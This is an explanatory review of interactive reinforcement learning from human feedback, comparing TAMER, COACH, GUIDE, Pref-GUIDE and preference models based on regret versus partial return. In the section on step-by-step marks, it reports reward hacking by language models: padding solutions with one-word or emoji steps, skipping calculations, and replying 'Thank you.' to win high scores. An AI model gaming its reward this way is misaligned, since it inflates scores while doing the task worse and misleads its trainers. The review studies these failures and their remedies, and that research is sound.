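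Starting with high values for unexplored places would push the robot to explore, but it would spend a long time doing things the trainer had just punished. Trainers would probably find this frustrating and conclude that it wasn't learning. Knox and Stone suggested less optimistic starting values, such as an estimate of the average reward, but did not test them.

With these local updates, a continuing task no longer had a clear benefit over an episodic one. A third group of 18 people trained aVI-TAMER in the episodic maze, and their robots did about as well as those in the continuing maze. The continuing version may have made good behaviour last longer. Among robots that completed a perfect trip early, 4 of 11 in the continuing maze later relapsed, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic maze (p = 0.09).

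The recorded mountain car feedback gives a more favourable result for continuing tasks when used with another algorithm that favours nearby states. In the continuing version, the car returned to the start each time it reached the top. It did better than in the episodic version at every γ from 0.3 up, and at γ = 0.99 it reached the top about 153 steps sooner on average. Even so, its performance was best at γ = 0.7 and fell steadily above that, with especially poor results above 0.9.

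### Adding a way to fail

Trainers in an episodic maze can prevent positive circuits simply by punishing every action. The robot then heads for the water because arriving ends the punishment. But this works only if every possible ending is a good one. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, the discounted return is about −17 for walking 19 steps to the water and about −5 for walking five steps into a pit, so a robot that receives only punishment will choose the pit.

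In the last of the six experiments, Knox and Stone added such a pit, closer to the start than the water. They tested both algorithms in both versions of the maze at γ = 0.99, with 14 to 16 trainers in each group. VI-TAMER in the continuing maze did best on every measure, and four of its six comparisons with the neighbouring groups were significant at the 5% level.

In the episodic maze, however, aVI-TAMER reached the water ten times more often than VI-TAMER did (p = 0.04), although it is the worse optimiser. Knox and Stone suspect aVI-TAMER was less likely to find the positive circuits. If so, improving the algorithm without changing its objective would have made the robot worse at its task. The other two measures showed no significant difference, so the evidence that the worse optimiser did better is modest.

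### Step-by-step marks for language models

The same arithmetic applies when a language model solves a math problem and receives a score for each step. The scores usually come from a process reward model, a learned function that predicts whether each step is correct. If training adds up the scores, a longer solution can get a higher total than a better but shorter one.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on the sum of the scores a reward model gave each step of its solution, plus a reward for a correct final answer. The model learned to pad its solutions with steps that contained a single word or an emoji. In one example, these steps scored 0.12 to 0.20 each, but the total reached 146. Accuracy on a standard set of problems fell from 24.9% before training to 11.2% after the first round. A model trained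 only on the correctness of its answers scored 30.6%.

Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. One subtracts a threshold from each mark and caps the result at 0, so an extra step can never raise the total. This resembles the trainer who only punishes, but the separate reward for a correct answer keeps the model from treating every ending as equally good. The other remedy rewards each step with the difference between its mark and the next step's. Most of the marks then cancel, so the total no longer depends on the number of steps. With both remedies, accuracy rose to 31.4%. This was less than one percentage point higher than with training on correct answers alone, so in this test the remedies mostly removed the harm. A program labelled the steps by checking whether another model could finish the solution correctly, so the experiment shows the danger of summing marks but provides little evidence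 about human judgement.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model using a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of individual steps. When they summed the reward model's marks, training collapsed after 25 updates. The language model learned to write introductory remarks about how to approach a problem, which earned good marks, and to leave out the calculations, which risked bad ones. By update 80, its average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30.

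They then scored each solution by its worst step. Suppose the marks are 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.7. Their sum is 1.9, and two more steps at 0.9 would raise it to 3.7, but the lowest mark would still be −0.5. Training with this rule remained stable for more than 200 updates, and the average score reached 49.3. Also checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3.

Rewarding individual steps can still lead models to pad their solutions. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites several studies in which models added correct but unnecessary steps. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models that earn partial credit by repeating early steps. Its scoring method subtracts 0.3 when a solution loops without reaching the answer.

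Scoring by the worst step can also be exploited. Without any answer checks, Cheng and colleagues' model eventually began to reply with "Thank you." or nothing. The reward model scores each step without information about whether anything follows, and it gave these replies high scores.

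## Tests of agents trained while the feedback standard shifts

When a trainer praises a clumsy robot for any progress and later expects more of it, the feedback standard changes while the robot is still learning. Bahrpeyma calls this interaction-driven non-stationarity and considers human feedback its clearest example. In theory, COACH should handle these shifts better than TAMER, which fits a model to labels from every stage of training. Few experiments have compared the two directly, and in most of them the trainer was a computer program or one of the researchers.

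### COACH and TAMER on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues tried both algorithms on a TurtleBot, a wheeled robot with a camera. It could go forward, go back, turn left, turn right or do nothing. One trainer taught it five behaviours with a pink ball and a cylinder.

| Behaviour | What the robot had to do | COACH | TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push–pull | Approach a distant ball, back away from a near one | Learned | Learned |
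| Hide | Turn away from a distant ball, back away from a near one | Learned | Learned |
| Ball following | Go to the ball | Learned | Learned |
| Alternate | Go back and forth between ball and cylinder | Learned | Failed |
| Cylinder navigation | Go to the cylinder, taught by leading the robot there with the ball | Learned | Failed |

Each behaviour took less than two minutes to train with COACH. The last two are compositional, meaning the trainer built them out of simpler behaviours.

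TAMER failed at these two tasks for different reasons, and only its failure in the alternate task has to do with shifting feedback. Cylinder navigation depended on COACH's long eligibility trace because the reward came at the end of the trip, and TAMER gave credit only to decisions from the last 0.8 seconds. In the alternate task, the robot learned what to do at the ball and then at the cylinder, but by then it had forgotten some of the first lesson and drifted off course. TAMER tended to forget in the other tasks too, so the trainer had to repeat earlier feedback.

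MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case to show how this forgetting can happen. The robot had to stay still whenever it saw the ball and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession, which added up to a large reward. The trainer then taught it to move forward with only the cylinder in view. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer rewarded it with a single press, it drove forward.

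An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the rapid presses taught TAMER to predict 5 for staying, and the later training taught it to predict 3 for moving forward, so the robot stays. The single press then gives staying a feedback value of 1. With a step size of 0.6, the prediction for staying falls to 5 + 0.6 × (1 − 5) = 2.6, and the robot now prefers moving forward. The trainer meant "yes, still right", but the regression lowered the prediction because the feedback was less than predicted. In COACH, the same press would have strengthened the correct behaviour.

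The case shows that weaker praise can make a TAMER agent unlearn a behavior, but not that this happens often. The rest of the study is qualitative, with no success rates or repeated trials. The only trainer was a co-author, who deliberately praised improvements strongly and then let the praise fade, a style that suits COACH but not TAMER. A trainer who kept praising at full strength might have had less trouble with TAMER, though with more button presses.

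### Simulated trainers in two grid worlds

The published version of the same paper adds a simulation in which an agent must cross an 8-by-5 grid to a goal while avoiding the cells on the direct line to it. MacGlashan and colleagues ran Q-learning, TAMER and COACH 99 times each with three kinds of feedback. The first was a task reward of +5 for the goal and −1 for each forbidden cell. The second added +1 for every step that matched an optimal policy. The third was the exact advantage of each action under the agent's current policy, so it changed as the agent learned.

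Shah and colleagues ran a similar comparison in a 10 by 10 grid, with E-COACH in place of COACH. They gave each agent 150 attempts of at most 1,000 steps and averaged the results over ten runs. For the correct-action labels, they gave 1 if the agent's action matched the correct one and 0 otherwise.

| Feedback | 8 × 5 grid (2017) | 10 × 10 grid (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Q-learning did well; TAMER could fail; COACH needed an eligibility trace | E-COACH and Q-learning did well; TAMER did badly |
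| Labels for correct actions | TAMER and COACH did well; Q-learning avoided the goal | All three did well |
| Advantage | COACH did best; TAMER and Q-learning often failed | E-COACH and Q-learning did well; TAMER struggled |

The two studies' results for TAMER may be closer than they look. Shah and colleagues note that their TAMER agent had difficulty with advantage feedback even though TAMER did well in the 2017 experiment, but the 2017 result was mixed. TAMER's median run was bad at first and roughly caught up with COACH after about ten attempts, while 29% of its runs never reached the goal in 100 attempts. The median hides those failures, whereas three complete failures in ten runs would pull the 2021 average well down.

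The researchers also used different versions of TAMER. The 2021 paper describes the original, which chooses actions greedily. When the feedback is the exact advantage, those choices receive only zeros, so the agent could stop learning. The 2017 agent avoided this problem by taking a random action 20% of the time. Its update, as written in the paper, also adds each label to a running total instead of moving a prediction towards the label. A small positive label can't lower a running total, so this version could not have abandoned an action after weak praise, as the robot did. Its failures must have had some other cause, and neither simulation reproduces the problem seen on the robot.

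The conflicting Q-learning results are harder to explain. With labels for correct actions in the 2017 grid, stepping away from the goal and back again forever is worth about 50 at the study's discount factor of 0.99, while entering the goal is worth about 5. Q-learning avoided the goal. The same loop should also have drawn Q-learning away from the goal in the 2021 grid, unless the rewards continued after the goal or the discount factor was below about 0.62, and the 2021 paper specifies neither. With advantage feedback, Q-learning did badly for most of the 2017 test, and 14% of its runs were still doing badly after 100 attempts, but it did well in 2021. Shah and colleagues suspect that carefully reducing its learning rate could stabilise it.

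Both simulations used exact advantages, which a human trainer can only estimate. The experiments therefore test how each algorithm behaves if people's feedback equals the advantage, but they don't test how closely real feedback matches it.

### Versions for neural networks

Deep TAMER and Deep COACH extended the two approaches to agents whose only input is images. Warnell and colleagues had nine people train Deep TAMER to play the Atari game Bowling. After 15 minutes of training, most of the agents scored higher than their trainers.

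*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* compared Deep COACH with Deep TAMER in a slowed-down version of Minecraft, with two of its authors as the trainers. In five trials, the agent had to walk to a gold block, and both algorithms soon reached it consistently. In three trials of a second task, the agent had to keep walking clockwise around a room. Deep COACH learned this in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 feedback signals, while Deep TAMER stopped often and in some trials permanently forgot what it had learned. The trainers gave less feedback as Deep COACH improved, but they had designed the algorithm and expected this to happen, so it is weak evidence of how other people would give feedback.

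Deep COACH loses part of the original algorithm's protection against shifting standards because it stores old feedback and learns from it repeatedly. It reweights each stored action to account for changes in how likely the agent is to choose it, but a +1 from the first minute remains a +1 in the tenth, even if the trainer would now criticise the same action. The agent had lapses late in training, which the paper traces to updates from stored experience. Outdated praise could have contributed, but so could the tendency of neural networks to forget earlier learning when trained on something new.

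### Fifty trainers and continuous scores

For *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 adults with no training in the tasks or the algorithms. The agent had three tasks: playing a version of Bowling, searching a maze for treasure while seeing only the parts it had already explored, and chasing a moving opponent through a maze. Participants scored the agent continuously by moving the mouse up and down in a window, so they never had to decide whether to press a key. To allow for reaction time, the researchers shifted the scores back by two seconds in Bowling and one second in the mazes. They had chosen these values by testing the system on themselves.

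GUIDE treats these scores as reward, adding each one to the game's own reward and training an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the sum, with a discount factor of 0.99. Knox and Stone's experiments suggest that this should lead to positive circuits. In the mazes, however, the agent loses 1 point per step, and the trainer's score is never above 1. The total for any step before the target is therefore never positive, so the agent can't gain by looping, whereas reaching the target earns it 10 points. Bowling always ends after ten rolls. GUIDE's success in these games doesn't show that summing human feedback is safe in games without such a penalty or limit.

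Agents trained for ten minutes with a person and another ten without one. In the mazes, agents trained by the 15 people who scored best on a set of cognitive tests had success rates up to 30% higher than agents that learned from the game's reward alone. Across all 50 trainers, GUIDE beat a version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. In Bowling, all methods did about equally well. The comparison with Deep TAMER doesn't isolate the effect of how the algorithm interprets feedback, because GUIDE also received the game's reward and a richer signal from the trainer. Zhang and colleagues did not test COACH.

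For the second ten minutes, a neural network replaced the trainer. It had learned by regression to predict the trainer's score from the situation and the action. This method assumes that one fixed rule produced all the scores, although the same paper observes that people's criteria often change during training.

### From scores to comparisons

Ji and Chen kept GUIDE's recordings from all 50 people and replaced only this second stage. Their method, Pref-GUIDE, assumes that a person's standard may shift over ten minutes but should stay roughly constant for five seconds. It takes a window of ten consecutive scores, which covers about five seconds, and compares all 45 pairs. The clip with the higher score counts as preferred, unless the two scores differ by less than 5% of the feedback range, which counts as a tie. The window then moves forward by one score and the process repeats.

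A reward model learns from these pairs. It assigns a number r to each clip, and the predicted probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Only the difference between the two numbers matters, so a trainer who becomes stricter by the same amount towards everything leaves the comparisons unchanged.

Suppose a trainer at first gives 0.6 for exploring and 0.3 for standing still, then becomes stricter and gives −0.1 and −0.4. Exploring always scores 0.3 more. But the agent mostly stands still early on and mostly explores later, so the recording might contain eight early and two late scores for standing still, and two early and eight late scores for exploring. Standing still then averages 0.16 and exploring 0.04. An agent trained by regression on the raw scores would learn to stand still, even though exploring scores higher in every comparison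 within a window.

Comparisons don't help if the trainer changes their mind about what is good. Ji and Chen's evaluator first rewards exploration and later penalises it. In early windows, this evaluator would prefer exploring to heading straight for a target, and in late windows the reverse, so the reward model would receive contradictory pairs instead of contradictory scores.

A second version of Pref-GUIDE also pools people's judgements. It trains a separate reward model for each of the 50 evaluators, then averages the models' votes on every pair of clips. If 35 models favour clip A, 10 favour clip B and 5 favour neither, the pair gets the label (35 + 2.5)/50 = 0.75. A final reward model learns from these averaged labels.

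After the human stage, agents trained for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each maze. With feedback from the 15 people who did best on the cognitive tests, the version without voting beat GUIDE's regression in all three games. With feedback from all 50, it did slightly worse than regression in the treasure hunt. The voting version did best in every condition, and in both mazes it also beat an expert-written reward based on distance to the target and area explored. Ji and Chen show these results as learning curves averaged over five runs.

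Part of voting's advantage probably comes from the amount of feedback. In the mazes, a model based on one person uses ten minutes of scores, while the voting model uses more than eight hours. Ji and Chen also trained one model on everyone's combined data. It did better than voting in Bowling but worse in the mazes, so how the feedback was combined also mattered in the mazes.

### Drift or noise

To show that people's standards had drifted, Ji and Chen used an image-recognition network to describe each clip as a list of numbers, then plotted the clips with similar ones close together and coloured each point by its score. In the mazes, neighbouring clips often had very different scores. For one evaluator, they also picked out pairs of nearly identical clips at least 100 steps apart and found that their scores were quite different.

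Either drift or careless scoring by the trainer would produce this picture. The colours represent scores, not time, so the plot can't show whether scores moved steadily in one direction. Some of the mismatch could also come from reaction times that differ from the assumed one second, or from details that matter to a person but don't affect the image network's output.

Removing the five-second window gives better evidence. The agents did worse when Ji and Chen compared clips from the whole session instead. If the scores contained only independent random errors, two distant clips would be as easy to compare as two close ones. Something that changes slowly must therefore affect the scores. It could be the trainer's standard, but also tiredness or where the hand rests on the mouse. Maze episodes last at most 15 seconds, so a short window also tends to pair clips from the same episode, which may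 be easier to compare for reasons unrelated to drift.

A cleaner test is to have people judge the same thing again later. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) did this with research ideas. Between two rounds, the rating of an unchanged idea written by people rose by 0.44 points, while ratings of AI-generated ideas rose by 0.29, so the AI ideas' higher ratings may not reflect progress. Comparisons may be less vulnerable to this kind of drift. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that during 2024 people became more likely to reject both answers from the same pairs of language models, but their choices of the better answer showed no trend. Replaying a few early clips near the end of each GUIDE session would have provided the same check.

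### Simulated and human ratings

Many researchers avoid these complications by simulating the trainer. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) tested how much this matters for its method, R4, which learns a reward function from ratings of short clips. R4 takes one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by their predicted total reward, and reduces the mean squared difference between those ranks and the human ratings. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but R4 ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the error is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. Like Pref-GUIDE, R4 uses the order of the judgements, not the distances between them.

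Eight people rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. They chose their own scales, of 4 to 12 classes, and often gave different ratings to clips with similar scores in the simulator. Even so, agents trained on their ratings of the arm did almost as well as agents trained on simulated ratings. R4 also beat an earlier rating method on human data. For the hopping robot, its average return was 1,410, compared with 724 for the earlier method.

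The small gap is encouraging for simulations of this particular task, but the study couldn't show much about shifting standards. People rated a fixed set of clips, so no agent was improving in response to their ratings. The researchers had drawn the clips at random from a finished training run, so raters probably didn't see better behaviour later, when they might have become stricter. Under these conditions drift acts much like random error, which Kharyal and colleagues show R4 can tolerate as long as better clips get higher ratings on average. That condition could fail with a live agent, because a rater who has come to expect more might give a good clip a 2 after giving a mediocre one a 3 earlier.

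The raters also had more guidance and expertise than most users would. The instructions explained which movements were better and worse, and seven of the eight participants worked in computing, three of them in reinforcement learning. In separate simulated tests with a learning agent, Kharyal and colleagues did imitate changing standards by dividing bad clips into finer classes at first and merging those classes later. This change is mild, because merging two classes never reverses the order of two clips.

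For *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of learning from preferences, published between 2012 and 2024. Fewer than half had tested their algorithm with people other than their own authors. Of the studies with human participants, only 41% included non-experts. The survey doesn't cover live feedback, but Zhang and colleagues report that most studies in that area use fewer than ten trainers, often including the designers.

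## Preference comparisons: reward or advantage?

A rater who becomes stricter towards everything still picks the same clip out of two, so comparisons are unaffected by that kind of shifting standard. But they don't show what the rater is judging. Someone may prefer one clip of a robot because they like what happened in it or because they think the robot made better decisions in it, and their choice can depend on which of these they judge. A designer who trains on comparisons therefore still has to decide whether the feedback describes reward or advantage.

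### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A rater sees two short segments of behaviour of equal length and picks the better one or judges them equally good. The reward model, usually a neural network, gives every step a number, and the sum of these numbers is the segment's score.

The Bradley–Terry model of choice, the formula from Pref-GUIDE, predicts the probability that the rater picks the first segment. This probability is a logistic function of the first segment's score minus the second's, so equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 4 gives 98%.

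Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.31 if that probability was 73%, and 1.31 if it was 27%. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69. An answer of "equal" counts half towards each segment, so its loss can't fall below 0.69. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent to maximise the sum of the model's numbers, as if they were rewards.

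### Partial return and regret

Most work of this kind assumes that raters compare partial returns, which means they count the rewards inside each segment and nothing before or after it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret instead. Let V*(s) be the value of state s under the best possible policy. If every action has a certain outcome, then

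regret = V*(start) − [rewards in the segment + V*(end)]

The bracketed term is the highest total reward the agent can still reach after acting as it did in the segment. Regret is the highest total reward available at the start of the segment minus this term. It equals the negative of the sum of the segment's optimal advantages, A*(s, a), so a segment with only optimal actions has a regret of 0, and any suboptimal action raises it.

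*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with two segments from a task in which every step gives a reward of −1 and γ is 1. The agent walks two steps towards the goal in one segment and two steps away from it in the other, so both have a partial return of −2. Suppose both start five steps from the goal, where V* is −5. Walking towards the goal leaves three steps, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Walking away leaves seven, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Raters should pick each segment half the time if they compare partial returns, but should pick the walk towards the goal 98% of the time if they compare regret.

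The two accounts can also predict opposite choices. In an example from the 2022 paper, one car speeds towards a brick wall, while another escapes a crash with only a scrape. The second car has the lower partial return, because its segment includes the penalty for the scrape and the first car's segment ends before the crash. Most people would presumably prefer the second car's driving.

When luck plays a part, regret measures the quality of the decision, regardless of the outcome. Buying a lottery ticket has the same regret whether the ticket wins or loses, because it was a poor bet either way. A rater who cares about results might still prefer the winning ticket. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), therefore treats the change in expected return as a separate model of preferences, in which the rater adds the segment's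 rewards to the change in state value, so good luck counts in the segment's favor. When luck plays no part, this model ranks segments exactly as regret does. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a related model, in which people add the rewards they saw to the rewards they expect afterwards.

Regret and partial return rank two segments the same way if both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no randomness. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes simulated raters who compare only whole trajectories, because labelling short segments by partial return doesn't match human judgement. Comparing whole trajectories makes it harder for the algorithm to identify which steps made the difference.

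### Choices in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues built a game to test which account better fits people's preferences. In the game, a van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars and hitting a sheep costs 50, and either one ends the trip. Each move costs 1 or 2 dollars depending on the road surface, coins earn 1 and roadblocks cost 1. Participants learned these amounts by driving the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. Removing people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

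Regret predicted these preferences best, with an average loss of 0.57 on held-out comparisons, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The differences are modest. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to a typical probability of about 57% for the rater's choice, and a loss of 0.62 corresponds to about 54%.

A second analysis shows more directly that people consider more than the rewards inside a segment. It included only pairs with the same difference in partial return, so partial return could not explain why choices varied from pair to pair. Choices still correlated with the change in state value from start to end (rank correlations of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001).

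Participants knew the rewards and were told to maximise the van's total earnings, which may have encouraged them to think about the rest of the trip. But the researchers designed the game so that bad driving was easy to spot and the best route was hard to find, which should count against regret.

The choice of account of preferences also affected what an agent learned. With training sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, reward models based on regret led to near-optimal driving more often than those based on partial return. With 180 or more, both always did. However, the researchers had collected part of the data solely to help the partial return model, and without that data, the model led to driving worse than random.

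### What comparisons can't reveal

Knox and colleagues call one of these accounts identifiable if unlimited comparisons from raters who followed it exactly would always let an algorithm learn a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one.

Regret passes this test. A segment has a regret of 0 if every action in it is optimal and more than 0 otherwise, so the top-ranked segments contain exactly the optimal actions in each state. Any reward function that reproduces all the preferences must rank the same segments at the top, and therefore must have the same optimal policies.

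Partial return fails in three situations. The most important for training agents is when episodes can differ in length. Suppose the reward model adds a constant c to the reward for every step. Two segments of n steps both gain nc, so the difference between their scores and the predicted preference stay the same. The comparisons therefore contain no information about c, but the agent's behaviour can depend on it. In the walking task, the reward for every step is −1, so the best policy is to reach the goal quickly. Adding c = 2 changes that reward to 1, and the best policy becomes never reaching the goal.

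Comparisons alone don't determine the zero point of the reward, which an agent that can end its task needs in order to decide whether to continue. If raters judge segments by regret, their preferences do depend on the zero point, because adding 2 to every reward changes which actions are optimal and therefore which segments raters prefer. Designers who assume partial return often avoid the problem by making all episodes equally long, so that adding a constant to every reward changes every policy's return by the same amount.

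Partial return can also fail when raters never make errors. For example, a gamble might win a prize or lose 10 with equal probability, while a safe option is worth 0. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11, when it averages +0.5, but not if the prize is 9, when it averages −0.5. A rater who compares outcomes ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing in both cases, so the rater's choices don't distinguish them. A noisy rater's choices would reveal more, since the frequency of errors shows how far apart two outcomes are. A rater who compares regret would prefer a losing gamble to playing safe when the prize is 11, because taking the gamble was the right decision.

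The remaining failure occurs with one-step segments. These contain no later rewards to discount, so choices between them provide no information about γ, even though γ can determine which policy is best.

These results assume ideal raters who can give unlimited comparisons. Knox and colleagues also ran simulations with limited data, using each account to generate preferences in 100 random versions of the delivery game and then to learn from those preferences. The regret account produced near-optimal policies more often at every training set size.

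### When an algorithm mistakes advantage for reward

If people compare behaviors by regret, most reward models were trained on a wrong assumption about how people form preferences. Many agents trained with these models still work well, and Knox and colleagues (2023) try to explain why.

The logistic formula sums one number per step over the segment, and it doesn't specify what that number represents. The best-fitting numbers are rewards if raters compare partial returns, and optimal advantages (A*) if they compare regret. The training code is the same in both cases, so a designer who assumes partial return when raters compare regret ends up with an estimate of A* and calls it a reward model. The simplest correct way to use that estimate is to act greedily, taking the action with the highest number in each state. Designers usually run reinforcement learning on the numbers instead, maximising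 their sum.

With exact advantages, the extra step does no harm. The best action in each state has an optimal advantage of 0 and every other action has less. The proof has three steps:

1. No reward is above 0, so no policy can collect a total above 0 from any state.
2. An agent that always takes an action scoring 0 collects exactly 0, so the best achievable value is 0 in every state.
3. The value of an action is its own score plus γ times the value of the next state, which is 0. The action with the highest score is therefore also the best in the long run, whatever γ is.

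This is a special case of potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues analysed in 1999. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, so the intermediate terms cancel in the discounted return. They identified V* as an especially good choice for Φ, and with that choice the shaped reward equals A* on average. V* is the optimal policy's value function, so it stays fixed while the agent learns, unlike the values used to define the advantages in COACH.

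This kind of shaping also speeds up learning because the immediate score shows which action is best. In simulations, Q-learning needed the least experience with exact advantages, more with learned estimates of them, and the most with the true rewards.

Estimated advantages can again be shifted by an arbitrary constant, because the fitting does not force the best action in each state to score exactly 0. The effect is the same as when a generous trainer adds the same amount to every label. A greedy agent is unaffected because the order of the actions stays the same, but an agent that adds up the scores may find a loop with a positive total.

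Knox and colleagues turned this into a rule for tasks without randomness or discounting. The summing agent will never finish if any loop has a positive total score, and it will always finish if every loop has a negative total. It should therefore do worse than the greedy agent when this bias conflicts with the best behavior in the real task, and it can do better when the bias helps.

They tested the rule in 1,080 runs on 90 very small grids. The best policy was to finish in 60 of the grids and to keep going forever in the other 30. The summing and greedy agents performed differently in only 75 runs, and 73 of these followed the rule. In the other two, both agents did nearly as well as possible.

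The rule explains failures after the fact but doesn't prevent them, because the researchers could not say what determines whether a learned loop ends up positive or negative. One fix is to subtract each state's highest score from all the scores in that state, so that the best action scores 0. This removed every difference between the two agents on the same 90 grids, but it would damage a reward model whose raters really had compared partial returns.

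The researchers therefore prefer to change the training data. When a segment reaches the end of the task early, they fill the remaining steps with the agent staying in place and receiving a reward of 0. Raters then compare moving with having finished, which gives the scores a rough zero point. In 30 larger grids, this moved the best score in each state closer to 0, though not all the way.

A program that followed the regret account exactly generated all of these preferences. The experiments therefore show that the mistake is often harmless if people do compare regret.

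### Treating each reply as a one-step problem

Language model training compares replies to the same prompt. In the systems that Knox and colleagues discuss, each segment is a single step, consisting of a complete reply. The reward model learns to score each reply, and training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. This training treats each reply as the whole task, which amounts to setting γ to 0.

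This is odd if the score is a reward, because an agent is meant to add up rewards over the whole task, and a conversation usually continues after a reply. Designers could choose a higher γ, but they can't work out which value to use from one-step comparisons. The standard reading thus needs two assumptions that nobody has justified: that raters care only about the immediate benefit of a reply, and that the model is right to ignore everything that comes later.

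Neither assumption is needed if the score is an advantage. Suppose a user asks for help with a tax form but leaves out an important detail. One reply guesses, and another asks for the detail. The question doesn't help the user yet, but a rater may prefer it because it leads to a better answer. That preference already takes the later turns into account, so the model only has to pick the reply with the highest score, which the proof shows is right for any γ. The computation is the same as before, and only its justification changes. TAMER's designers had justified myopic learning from trainers' praise in much the same way.

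A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and some systems treat this as a reinforcement learning problem of its own, with a reward of 0 until the last token. This method of finding a high-scoring reply works the same way whether preference comparisons are read as reward or as advantage.

The argument shows that the advantage reading is more coherent, but it doesn't show that raters follow it. The delivery game involved no language, and a hurried rater may judge only the reply on the screen. The advantage reading would matter more if designers trained models on the total score of a whole conversation, because they would then be adding up advantages, with the usual risk that the arbitrary constant favours long conversations or short ones.

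Learning a true reward function from regret would avoid this, but it takes a lot of computation because regret depends on V*, which changes every time training adjusts the reward function. In the delivery game, the researchers approximated V* by reusing a library of policies they had computed beforehand, which would be much harder to do for a language model.

### Learning the policy without a reward model

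Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid this cost by fitting the policy itself to the comparisons. They use a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied, with a constant α that sets how much variety counts. In that version, the optimal advantage and the optimal policy determine each other:

A*(s, a) = α ln π*(a|s)

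An action's advantage can therefore be replaced by the logarithm of its probability, scaled by α. A segment's score is then the discounted sum of α ln π(a|s) over its steps, and training adjusts the policy until these scores predict the raters' choices. For example, if α is 1 and the policy takes one action 80% of the time and another 20%, their scores are −0.22 and −1.61. The logistic formula then predicts that a rater comparing the two actions will pick the first 80% of the time.

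The algorithm needs neither a reward model nor a separate stage of reinforcement learning. The arbitrary constant also disappears. Probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the algorithm can't raise all the scores by the same amount.

Hejna and colleagues prove that the method finds the optimal policy given unlimited preferences from raters who compare regret with some noise. With limited data, many policies can fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions no rater has seen. In simulated robot-arm tasks using camera images, the method matched earlier methods that used reinforcement learning, ran 1.6 times as fast and needed a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per segment, it beat them on five of six tasks.

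### Whether raters can recognise the best behaviour

To judge regret, a rater has to know what the best policy would have achieved. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that they assume raters know this, and they expect the assumption to hold less well when raters lack expertise. It is plausible when raters judge a van's route on a small grid, but much less so when they judge a long legal argument or a proof that they couldn't have written.

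Even an expert rater may be wrong to assume that the trained agent will behave optimally. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if a rater prefers it and the trained car drives imperfectly, the car may go over the edge.

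Suppose the risky road leads to a junction where the correct turn is worth +1 and the wrong turn −1, while the safe road is worth 0. A perfect agent gets +1 from the risky road, so the rater should prefer it. An agent that takes the wrong turn 60% of the time averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 there, so for that agent the rater should prefer the safe road.

Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace A* with the advantage under the policy that the rater believes the agent will follow. They argue that raters should ideally base this belief on what the agent will be able to do after training. In simulations, agents usually did best when raters' beliefs were close to this ideal, and often did worse when raters assumed perfect behaviour. That assumption is right if the agent can represent any policy and learns from unlimited, error-free preferences.

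In an accompanying experiment, information about an agent's abilities significantly changed which segments people preferred. Similarly, in the three-dog experiment, people praised a mediocre step by a dog they believed to be bad. The optimal advantage, A*, can't explain that praise, since it was the same for that step whichever dog took it. So a comparison may depend on the agent's policy through the rater's opinion of that policy.

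*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) uses a model that requires less of the rater. In this model, raters add the rewards in a segment to their estimate of how the agent they are watching will do afterwards. They can form this estimate by imagining more of the same behaviour, without knowing the best policy.

Segment length therefore involves a trade-off. Judgments of short segments depend heavily on the rater's estimate of the future, but long segments take more time to judge, so the rater compares fewer of them. If the estimate is off by up to ν, it contributes γᴸ⁻¹ν to the error bound for segments of L steps. With γ = 0.99, this is 0.96ν for 5 steps and 0.61ν for 50. The part of the bound due to having fewer segments grows with the square root of L, so it is about three times as large for 50 steps as for 5.

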